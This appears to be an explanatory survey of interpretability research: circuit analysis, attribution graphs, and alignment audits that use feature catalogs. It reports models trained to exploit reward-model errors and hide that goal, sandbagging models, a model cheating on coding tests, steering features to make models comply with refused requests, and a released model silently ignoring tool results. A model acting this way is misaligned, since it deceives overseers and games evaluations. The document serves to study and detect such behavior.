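In Gemma 2 2B, the one model tested, circuits made of SAE features resembled neuron circuits rather than combining the strengths of both kinds of circuit, even though each feature is supposed to stand for a single property. Average reuse was 17.3 percent, compared with 9.4 percent for neurons, and the specificity gap was about the same. The one advantage of feature circuits was that they had about a tenth as many parts.

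Changing the ranking method altered the circuits more than changing the task did. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLP blocks overlapped by 0.23 on average, whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. For neurons, the two methods' circuits overlapped by 0.16. Two readers whose diagrams of the same behavior came from different methods could therefore start editing the same model in largely different places.

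### Shared parts as general machinery

Li and Subramani suggest that the overlap may reflect how the models work rather than a defect in the diagrams. Training may produce parts that serve many tasks, which may help models generalize. In Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, as heads often do when they have nothing to retrieve. Another attended strongly to the tokens relevant to the task, such as the digits in addition and the names in the indirect-object task. Li and Subramani call this evidence preliminary and did not analyze the MLP blocks.

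Li and Subramani argue that two tasks can use the same parts of a model without sharing an algorithm, because both may depend on parts that every task needs. This objection also applies to an earlier study's finding that GPT-2 medium uses many of the same heads for the indirect-object and Colored Objects tasks. The objection is somewhat weaker against that study because its circuit for choosing a later year shared few parts with the indirect-object circuit, and because its experiments changed what particular heads attended to instead of only removing them.

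If the shared parts are general-purpose, a more accurate diagram would show the overlap but wouldn't make them safer to edit. That would require changing the network itself. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) supports this. Its experiments varied only the model, keeping the data and unlearning methods fixed. Under all three methods tested, removing chosen knowledge did less harm to the rest in models where different kinds of knowledge were more separate.

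### Working from the diagram alone

Suppose someone wants to remove a model's ability to add and has a diagram of the heads and MLP blocks it uses for addition. The diagram is a good guide to which parts will matter on the next sum, but it doesn't show that Boolean logic and science questions depend on many of the same parts, because its maker studied only addition. The person editing the model could discover the overlap by comparing diagrams of several tasks or by testing the edited model on those tasks. A diagram of one behavior doesn't include the kind of warning that group A could give in Naur's compiler case, that a patch would harm the rest of the design.

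A neuron diagram would be safer to edit from, but the reader would learn little from it about how the model handles any particular sum. A list of recurring parts can also omit the parts an editor needs to change. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani removed the 256 SAE features that recurred across examples of the indirect-object task, and the model still chose the right name every time. Removing the top features for each example separately made the right name far less likely. They concluded that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from one example to the next.

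## Attribution graphs used by people who did not devise them

An attribution graph covers a single prompt, so it can show features that matter only there, such as those that select the name in one indirect-object sentence. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in March 2025. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anyone can now make such a graph on Neuronpedia, but reading one is still slow and depends on many choices.

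### How the method builds a graph

An MLP block transforms its input nonlinearly, so the effect of a feature before the block on a feature after it depends on everything else in the activation. To get around this, researchers train a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose features take the place of the MLP neurons. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of the MLP blocks at that layer and all later ones:

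a_ℓ = σ(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a_1 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists the values of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ approximates the output of that layer's MLP block. The function σ and the training loss work much as they do for an SAE. The researchers again choose the number of features and the strength of the sparsity penalty. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active at each token, and its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7 percent.

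Replacing all the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*. In a test on a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original for only half of the prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted incorrectly or with very high confidence. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected copy for each prompt. They add *error nodes*, which supply what the transcoder failed to reconstruct, and they fix the attention weights and normalization factors at their values in the original run. On that prompt, the copy matches the original's activations and outputs exactly. It may still compute them differently, and so respond differently when someone changes a feature.

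In this copy, features affect later features linearly. Each edge is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a weight, and the later feature's input is the sum of the edges into it. Suppose a feature for saying "Austin" receives input from a Texas feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5, a capital-city feature with activation 3 and weight 0.4, and an error node that adds 0.3. The edges are 2, 1.2 and 0.3, which add up to 3.5. If the feature needs an input of 3 to fire, it fires here, but without the Texas feature its input would be 1.5 and it would not fire.

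Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program prunes the graph. It scales the edges into each node to add up to 1, ignoring their signs, and measures influence along all paths as

B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A is the matrix of scaled edges, A² covers paths of two edges, and so on. If the Texas feature supplies 0.6 of the input to the "Austin" feature, which supplies 0.5 of the input to the answer, this path contributes 0.3. The analyst decides how much of the total influence to keep. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for a prompt that asks for an acronym. *Completeness* is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that the remaining graph explains.

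| Influence to keep | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The analyst then labels the remaining features and groups those with a similar role into *supernodes*. In one acronym prompt, the researchers grouped three features that responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, because all that mattered there was that the word starts with D. They grouped features by meaning, effect or connections, depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate, and found no automated method that covered every case. They also left out features they considered boring, such as those that only register that a prompt is about math, so they did not measure whether the simplified diagrams were sufficient to produce the behavior.

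Finally, the analyst tests the diagram on the original model by suppressing or activating a supernode and checking whether other supernodes and the answer change as expected. The analyst chooses how strong the change is and which layers to apply it to. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Some of the agreement with the graph is automatic, because the procedure holds activations fixed within the chosen range. Lindsey and colleagues therefore relied most on changes in the model's answer.

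### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found in the graph that the model works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls the capital of Texas, but also uses a memorized link between the two cities. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate features for naming a capital, and the "Texas" and capital-naming features both lead to features for saying "Austin". The memorized link appears as edges that go directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

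The intervention results were mostly consistent with this. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals.

The researchers then made a second graph from a prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of "California" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones during the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in places that were not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

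Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured these effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. But the groups reflect judgment. For example, one feature in the "Texas" group responds to law and government in Texas, which is irrelevant to this prompt but might matter in another. They also noticed a late feature that makes "Austin" less likely just when the model is about to output it, much like the negative heads in GPT-2.

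A reader with only the finished diagram could predict that swapping the states would change the answer to Sacramento, but so could someone who had guessed that the model works in two steps. Addition is a harder test because few people would guess the mechanism. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place and kept the tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

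They could also check their labels for addition features, because they could test each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Many of the labels they had based on example texts were wrong. For example, they had thought a feature for "6 + 9" was for any sum ending in 5, including 7 + 8. They expect such mistakes to be worse for subjects like refusals, where no complete check exists.

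### How often a graph explains the answer

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from these successes, and say that even there they describe only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Because they invented the method and were judging their own satisfaction, the estimate does not measure how often another reader would be satisfied or how often the insight was correct.

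One reason attribution graphs fail is that they hold attention patterns fixed. A graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph mainly showed that the model had copied the letter B from the correct option, 1945, but not how it knew that option was correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this omission made their graphs "essentially useless".

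Error nodes can also make a behavior impossible to trace, since nothing in the graph explains where they come from. When the researchers asked for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but they could not trace what had triggered the refusal because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. Standard graphs also contain only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. A standard graph does not show that this suppression is the reason the model answers.

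The features are often narrower than the concepts in the diagrams. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. A supernode called "say 'during'" would therefore consist of different features across prompts.

They also measured how well graphs predict the effects of interventions. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much ablating the first feature affected the second. Predictions were reasonably good for effects a few layers later and much worse after many layers. Lindsey and colleagues warn that an audit with these graphs could easily miss a dangerous computation, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

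### Replications outside Anthropic

In May 2025, participants in Anthropic's Fellows program released Circuit Tracer, an open-source library for making attribution graphs of small open models. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, independently released another library, and the company Goodfire wrote its own version for internal use. The published description was evidently good enough for experienced engineers to rebuild the method. It is harder to establish whether outsiders could also learn what a graph means.

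Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, later described these replications on Neuronpedia. The site's users had by then generated more than 7,000 graphs. They report that the replications reproduced many of the original findings but also contained gaps and parts that could not be interpreted. The Dallas result recurred most clearly. In Gemma 2 2B, a much weaker model than Claude 3.5 Haiku, "Texas" features again became active before features for saying "Austin", and direct paths from Dallas again ran alongside this indirect route.

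Other findings depended on the method. Earlier research had found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, much like the small networks that add on a clock face. Attribution graphs of addition showed separate "lookup table" features for particular combinations of digits instead of a helix. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suspect that transcoders break up such geometric structures because training rewards them for preserving information but not shape.

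Goodfire's study of GPT-2 raised a similar problem. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to continue with a number above 11. The graph contained some features that promoted larger numbers only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, and others that promoted large numbers regardless. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with the task. The mechanism in the graph differed somewhat from the one that Michael Hanna and others had found earlier by other methods. A reader cannot tell from the graph alone whether GPT-2 uses these separate rules or the transcoder has split one general mechanism into several features.

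A graph of one sum can show how the model adds 57 and 39, but a reader has to compare many graphs to find out how it adds numbers in general. There was also less to find in the small models, whose mechanisms were often less "exciting" than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and work to extend the tools to larger models was still under way.

The original team took a substantial part in all this work. Four of the joint report's 18 authors (Jack Lindsey, Emmanuel Ameisen, Joshua Batson and Callum McDougall) had also co-written the 2025 papers, and Lindsey and Ameisen are credited as co-authors of Circuit Tracer. Ameisen also worked with Hanna on a 2026 study of whether language models plan their rhymes, a question from the original papers. Group A advised group B on Naur's compiler in a similar way. The replications show that the method works on other models, but they do not show what readers can learn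 from a graph without being able to ask the method's inventors. EleutherAI's and Goodfire's separate implementations come closer to showing this, although the people involved were already specialists.

### What newcomers did by hand

Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained person can spot key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually get the overall picture in one or two hours. One user outside Anthropic, without that training, began with the Dallas graph and spent several days printing out activations and annotating them by hand. This work led to probe prompting, a method that *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) presents as a way to reduce the human labor of labeling supernodes.

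Probe prompting tests each feature on short new texts that vary one concept at a time, such as "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas". If a feature always peaks on the word "Texas", the program puts it in a "Texas" group. If it peaks on "is" just before "Austin", the program treats it as a feature for saying "Austin". The distinction between features that respond to a word and features that prepare the next one emerged during the days of hand annotation.

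In the Dallas graph, one feature had the automatic label "AssemblyCulture". Its strongest example was an official Texas document that mentioned Austin, and probe prompting labeled the feature as related to Texas. The catalog entry contained the evidence a reader needed to understand the feature's role in the graph, but the automatic label gave no hint of it.

The written rules worked less well outside the setting where their author had learned to read graphs. With a French version of an English prompt about opposites, the program at first found no valid groups. It needed French test sentences, a longer list of words to ignore, and then some corrections by hand. The early version also had not yet tested its groups by intervention. It relied mainly on scores for how much influence flows through the chosen features, and these scores hardly change when the same features are grouped differently.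 In a later version, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo point out that existing automatic labels often lack causal validation. Gonçalo Paulo was also an author of the joint report on Neuronpedia.

Researchers still normally analyzed attribution graphs by hand in 2026. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports a graph of a 14-turn conversation in which a model went from refusing a request to complying and then to producing degenerate text. The researchers started from the last output in Circuit Tracer's interface, followed the strongest edges back and grouped similar features. They found a plausible chain from nuclear weapons and AI safety to a feature for adversarial prompts. Another trace led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON", which they judged to have no coherent causal relationship to the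 output. Judging a trace by whether it makes sense favors explanations that the people reading the graph already expect.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) shows why such judgments need testing. It studies how a model detects that researchers have steered its activations. Ablating the 200 transcoder features that most strongly promoted the answer "Yes" had no measurable effect on detection, but ablating fewer than 200 features that directly suppressed "Yes" lowered the detection rate from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. Someone who worked back from the answer and picked the features that most strongly promoted it directly would have chosen the wrong ones. Ameisen and colleagues had likewise found that direct edges predict the effect of ablation less well than influence along all paths.

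Other researchers have applied the method to new kinds of target. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses it on the image generator FLUX.1, and its graphs for image features averaged more than 10,000 nodes before pruning. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds graphs by tracing back from a linear probe's score, then tests whether features in the graph predict that score on individual prompts. For toxicity, two features in the first layer accounted for most of the signal. For the sentiment of film reviews, the correlation for the best features was only 0.54, perhaps because negation and metaphor depend on the whole sentence. These researchers could evidently make graphs for their own purposes, but a list of features from a graph predicted some behaviors much better than others.

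### How much a graph depends on its settings

Two readers can get different graphs from the same model and prompt if they prune them differently. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, pruned each graph in nine ways, using 50 prompts for Gemma 2 2B and 20 for Llama 3.2 1B. On average, two versions of the same graph had a Jaccard overlap of 0.33 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama. If each version had 100 edges, an overlap of 0.33 would mean that they shared about 50.

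Parekh chose the settings to produce different views, combining strict node limits with loose edge limits and the reverse. Two analysts who both stayed near the default settings would probably agree more. Still, the low overlap means that an edge's presence in a published graph is weak evidence that it would appear under other reasonable settings.

The edges that appeared under all nine settings were more dependable. They formed a graph about one-fortieth the size of all nine versions combined, but accounted for about 81 percent of the total edge weight in Gemma and 89 percent in Llama. Parekh then copied activations at the nodes of these core graphs from one prompt to another with a different answer, and measured how far the output moved toward the first prompt's answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for randomly chosen nodes and 34.2 for all the nodes that appeared in any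 version. All the prompts were short factual questions, and graphs of longer reasoning may be less stable.

Parekh's study did not test whether graphs are stable across related prompts. The developer of probe prompting compared the graph for Dallas with the one for Oakland and found that they shared only 25 features, about 13 percent of those in the Dallas graph. Overlap was high in the first layers and low in the last ones, where features promote a particular city. But the groups of features corresponded closely, with "say Sacramento" taking the place of "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same correspondence in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

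On this evidence, a reader can apply the simplified Dallas diagram to Oakland, but not the list of features beneath it. Only the analyst's labels and groups carry over. To edit the model's answer to the Oakland prompt, the reader would still have to make a new graph to find out which features to change.

### AI agents as readers

Language models can now do some of the labeling and grouping. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a language model the descriptions of a graph's features and asked it to group them into supernodes. On automated measures, its supernodes were as interpretable as those made by people. It found a supernode for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. The researchers also had it annotate 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text, and another language model picked out interesting ones for people to review. *ADAG*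 (2026) describes another automated system, tested on capitals and on harmful medical advice.

The Dallas question and its variants have become a standard exercise, which makes success on them less informative. The answer has been public since March 2025, and a language model can name the state that contains Dallas without a graph. It could predict a "Texas" group from the labels "Dallas" and "capital" alone.

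Tan, Kabir and colleagues (2026) go beyond labeling in *Circuit Oracle*, which they presented at two workshops of ICML, a machine-learning conference. They built their system because experts need hours to get a safety-relevant insight from a graph. A user asks a question in ordinary language, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features, and several AI agents follow paths through the graph to answer it. The agents have had no special training for this, but for each task they get written instructions, called a skill, and suitable tools, such as one for steering transcoder features.

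Tan and colleagues tested the system on three tasks:

1. Detect spurious features in the circuit behind a probe, as in the classifier that used gender to identify nurses.
2. Find out what a model knows after training has taught it to keep that knowledge secret.
3. Get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, by intervening on its features.

They compared the system with methods designed for each task that do not use the attribution graph. According to their abstract, which gives no scores, the system's performance on all three tasks is "comparable to or exceeds" that of these baselines. This wording allows for ties. If the system only ties with a baseline, the graph may save someone the work of designing a special method, but it has not revealed anything that the special method missed.

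Even if the system clearly outperformed its baselines, that would not show how much the graph contributed, because the system also has capable agents, written instructions and steering tools that the baselines lack. An agent that can steer features may learn by trial and error which ones matter, and the graph may only shorten the list of candidates. The agent also uses its general knowledge to interpret the graph's labels. Poché and colleagues found that a language model predicting a classifier's answers can often do well while making little use of the explanation it has read.

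A fairer comparison would give the same agents the same instructions and tools, but no graph. Another version could keep the labeled nodes but connect them at random. If the agents did as well with random edges, they would be using the graph only as a list of features, as people did in the SHIFT experiment. A third test could use a graph from a run in which someone had replaced "Texas" with "California". An agent that relied on the graph would report California as the model's intermediate step, while one that relied on its own knowledge of geography would report Texas.

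Both the graph and the reader probably contribute. The graph records facts about one run that no reader could know in advance, such as the direct path from Dallas to Austin. The reader has to know that a feature peaking on "is" may be preparing the next word, or that an error node can hide the cause of a refusal. Tan and colleagues wrote some of this knowledge into instructions, and their agents' success suggests that general-purpose readers can use such documents. But those agents had already learned from enormous amounts of text, so their success would only show that a graph with instructions is enough for a very knowledgeable reader.

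## Audits in which investigators were given feature catalogs

An *alignment audit* is an investigation of an AI model for hidden or unintended behavior. For practice, researchers train a model to have a secret and give it to investigators who don't know what the secret is. An agent reading a graph about Dallas can use its knowledge of geography, but general knowledge helps much less here because the researchers chose the secret. If investigators with a feature catalog find the secret more often than equally able investigators without one, they have learned something about the model from the catalog.

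### A model trained to please its reward model

Developers often train a chatbot to give answers that get high scores from a *reward model*, a second network that has learned to imitate human ratings. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot may learn to exploit them.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers trained to seek high scores from reward models. They made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, and trained the model on documents that presented these errors as fact. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of the errors, and it exploited the other five as well. The 52 behaviors have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly score them highly, so the researchers concluded that the model was pursuing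 high scores in general. They also trained it never to disclose this goal.

### How three of four teams found the objective

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been made. After some open-ended work, each team saw one of the 52 behaviors and had to explain its cause and list other behaviors with the same cause. A correct answer had to attribute the behavior to errors in reward models and identify the 52 errors.

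| Team | Could read the training data | Reported time and method | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-performing team | Yes | One researcher found the key documents in 90 minutes with an SAE | Correct |
| Two other teams | Yes | No times reported; both found the key documents | Correct |
| Fourth team | No | No time reported | Incorrect |

Anthropic's announcement does not specify which teams used the other methods. Some auditors collected the model's odd answers, and some asked it to rate its own character (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy). Others wrote the beginning of its answer as a private note about what not to mention. The model sometimes continued the note by writing that it should not mention reward models.

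The best-performing team used the SAE as follows:

1. They gave the model the text "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors".
2. They looked through the features that became active.
3. For one of these features, they read the training passages on which it fired most strongly. The passages were about errors in reward models.
4. Once a team had found such documents, it could get the full list of errors by reading them or by asking the model what it knew about reward models.

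The feature led the team to the documents, which contained the explanation in plain English. So besides the SAE, this team needed the training data and a good idea of what to search for. Lack of data may also explain why the fourth team failed, though Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams' results.

The announcement does not report how much experience with SAEs the successful auditors had. Anthropic's interpretability team, which had developed the SAEs, helped run the study. Someone who has read thousands of features will notice an unusual one more quickly, so a newcomer may take longer than the 90 minutes.

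### Searching the documents without an SAE

After the game, the researchers, who now knew the answer, compared auditing techniques more systematically. (The announcement gives the number of techniques as eight in one place and nine in another.) They first tested whether the winning team had needed the SAE. They used the team's sentence as a query for *semantic search*, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to the query, and it found the documents about reward models as effectively as the SAE had. Much of the SAE's apparent advantage disappeared once the researchers tried a strong baseline, as had happened with the SAE probes that seemed to beat simpler methods.

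The SAE worked better when the researchers started from a symptom. For example, an auditor might notice chocolate in an omelette recipe and want to know why. A semantic search for the recipe returns more recipes. But among the features active while the model wrote the recipe, the researchers found some about reward-model errors alongside those about cooking. They turned these features on and off, and this editing test confirmed that the features caused the model to add chocolate. However, the researchers already knew which features to look for, so the result does not show how often an investigator without the answer would pick them out from the cooking features.

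Some techniques needed no access to the model's internals. In *user persona sampling*, the auditor has the model write the user's side of a conversation, a role in which it was not trained to keep secrets. In *third-person sampling*, the model continues a text about an assistant that behaves strangely. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original study found information about reward-model errors in 1.2 percent of samples with the first technique and 11.4 percent with the second. Those rates are low, but sampling takes little compute, and an auditor may need only one revealing sample.

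### The same audit with AI agents

People can play such an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so researchers have repeated it with AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent tools for chatting with the model, analyzing data and reading the model's features. The agent solved the game in 13 percent of runs, and it tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42 percent.

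The SAE in the original game had a further advantage because its training data included the planted documents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bricken and colleagues' agents could succeed with such an SAE but failed with one trained without the documents. In a real audit, nobody would know which documents to include.

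Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the audit again with an SAE trained only on general text. Their auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no information about the published game. The SAE did not reliably help the agents, whether or not they could also search the training data. The agents found features for single symptoms, such as chocolate in recipes, and could have compiled a fair list of symptoms from them. They found no feature for reward-model errors in general, which were the cause.

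Agents did better with a different tool, a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), in which one language model turns an activation vector h into a short description and another turns the description back into a vector ĥ. Training lowers the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², so the description has to preserve much of the information in the activation. An NLA writes new text for every activation, whereas a catalog has a fixed list of entries. Some details in its descriptions are made up, so the researchers trust themes that recur across several tokens more than any single detail.

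Agents with an NLA could find the cause without any training data. This comparison somewhat favors the NLA because its two parts, unlike the SAE, started as copies of the audited model, which had already learned from the planted documents. The researchers also changed an earlier grading scheme to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, though they checked the new grader against their own judgments of 22 reports.

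The agents' assumptions also affected their results. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training did better than those that could also search the later stages. Agents given all the data mostly searched the later stages, apparently because they expected misbehavior to start there. Agents given only the early text often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. The NLA gave these agents no further benefit.

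### Using a catalog made for another version of the model

Training an SAE for every model under audit is expensive, so an auditor might prefer one that is already published. In the open-source replication, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same planted documents, then trained it to exploit the errors and hide that it was doing so. User persona sampling and third-person sampling, which had worked on the original model, almost never worked on this one.

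They then examined it with an SAE that Goodfire had trained on the ordinary version of Llama. They added up each feature's activation at the token that marks the start of the assistant's answer, over all the prompts in one of their training sets, and inspected the 20 features with the highest totals. One of them, feature 30277, fired on four of the planted behaviors: giving a country's population in brackets, adding needless decimal places, recommending a film and encouraging the user to vote. The feature also fired on the planted documents, including their mentions of a fictitious Oxford study that had discovered the errors.

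In ordinary Llama, however, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms, and to some text about machine learning. A reader who looked it up in a catalog of ordinary Llama's features would have had little reason to connect it with film recommendations. Sheshadri and colleagues recognized the pattern by running the feature on their own model, already knowing which behaviors they had planted. They did not run an auditing game, and they say they are unsure whether finding this feature would have helped a team discover the objective.

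*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by a different group, was similarly inconclusive. Some of the models in its game deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. The investigating team did not use SAEs during the game because training them for each model would have taken too much time and effort. Afterwards, the researchers tried Goodfire's SAE on models whose secrets they now knew. For two models, the most active features included some for programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might have aroused suspicion. But features for a harmless behavior that the organizers had added as a distraction were also active. The researchers still disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped the team.

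### Measuring each tool's value in AuditBench

A single hidden behavior is a weak basis for comparing tools, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One behavior is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and another is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The team planted each behavior in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a stronger and a weaker method, which gave four models per behavior.

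The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing and usually had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviors, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with every tool, or 896 times per tool. A tool's marginal value is the agent's success rate with that tool minus its success rate with chat alone. This applies the kind of subtraction that Barez and colleagues proposed for explanations, with an AI agent as the reader.

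*Prefilling* means writing the beginning of the model's answer, and *text completion* means having the model continue a text outside the chat format. In the *scaffolded* versions of these tools and of user persona sampling, a second language model writes many varied prompts, and the agent sees all the results. Petri is an automated auditing program whose conversations the agent could read.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate | Change from chat alone |
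|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | – |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% | +22.5 points |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | 53.2% | +17.7 points |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% | +16.1 points |
| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% | −1.0 to −0.5 points |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% | −4.6 points |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% | −13.2 points |

SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. A steering vector made from the difference between honest and dishonest answers made the agents much less successful. With another vector, which imitated the effect of prefilling, the agents did better than with chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviors. Neither vector came from a feature catalog, so these results don't show how well an agent would do if it could steer features of its choice.

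How much it helped to look inside a model also depended on how the researchers had trained it. On models trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, the five tools that used the models' activations raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. After the stronger secrecy training, they lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points or slightly more, whichever way the researchers had planted the behavior. They did not match the best scaffolded tools in any group of models.

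In the best case for SAEs, the hidden behavior was skepticism about laws to regulate AI. On one of the models with this behavior, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE, after seeing features about AI governance and criticism of government and then asking about AI policy. But scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each succeeded in 15 runs. The researchers had used this model, among others, to tune the filter that selected which features to show the agent, so the SAE may help less on a new model.

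AuditBench tests a narrow way of using a catalog. The agent received one list of labeled features, which the researchers had extracted from 50 fixed prompts and filtered with a language model. It could not choose a text and see which features were active in it, so an auditor who noticed chocolate in a recipe could not check the features at that word. The team that won the original game had chosen its own prompt and then read the passages in which a feature was active. The result shows that a list of labels is of little use to such an agent, but not that catalogs are of little use in auditing.

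### Evidence that agents did not use

During development, the researchers tested the tools' output without an agent. In one test, a language model read all of a tool's output at once and made ten guesses. In another, a judge who already knew the hidden behavior decided whether individual outputs pointed to it. Some tools did well on these tests but did not help the investigator agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and offer three explanations for it.

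First, agents neglect useful tools. In two thirds of the runs where they had text completion, they never used it. In an earlier summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues noted that agents often called even a reliable tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary chat. Scaffolding helps because it performs many of the steps that agents would otherwise have to do themselves.

Second, some tools distract agents. When steered toward honesty, models often reported faults they did not have, which the agents then investigated. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, though none of the 14 behaviors was of that kind.

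Third, an agent can have good evidence and not see what it means. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that gave the expected answers to the test cases. The SAE showed the agents a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but did not check whether the model was cheating on tests.

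Naur's group B made a similar mistake. It had documentation of the compiler's facilities but did not see that they solved its problem. A judge who knows the hidden behavior can easily recognize a relevant feature, just as group A could immediately see what group B should have done. To use the same feature, the agent has to think of the right hypothesis among many. A producer who checks a catalog against behavior they already know is therefore likely to overestimate how much it will help someone else.

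However, the agents made the same kind of mistake with evidence in plain language. Petri's summaries of one model clearly described its growing enthusiasm over the course of a conversation, and agents mistook this for sycophancy. The gap is therefore partly due to how well the agents interpret evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues say it may narrow as agents become more capable. Since Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of Anthropic's smaller models, repeating the experiment with a stronger agent, and with experienced auditors for comparison, would show how much of the gap is due to the catalog.

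### Catalogs in audits of released models

Anthropic also uses these methods on models it intends to release. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25* credits the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, the safety report published with the model, with introducing audits based on mechanistic interpretability. In 2026, Anthropic used NLAs in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, along with SAE features in at least some cases.

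Auditors found that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. They gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and later relied on this earlier answer. To test this hypothesis, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made an attribution graph using SAE features. Features for numbers ending in 91, already active on the original problem, influenced the final answer more than a feature for numbers ending in 92 on the tool's output.

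*White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, describes a larger-scale use of features. A program flagged training transcripts in which certain features were active at or above the 99th percentile. One feature, labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", fired when the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. Auditors can use features this way to choose which transcripts to read, even if the labels are only roughly right, because they can judge the behavior from the transcripts.

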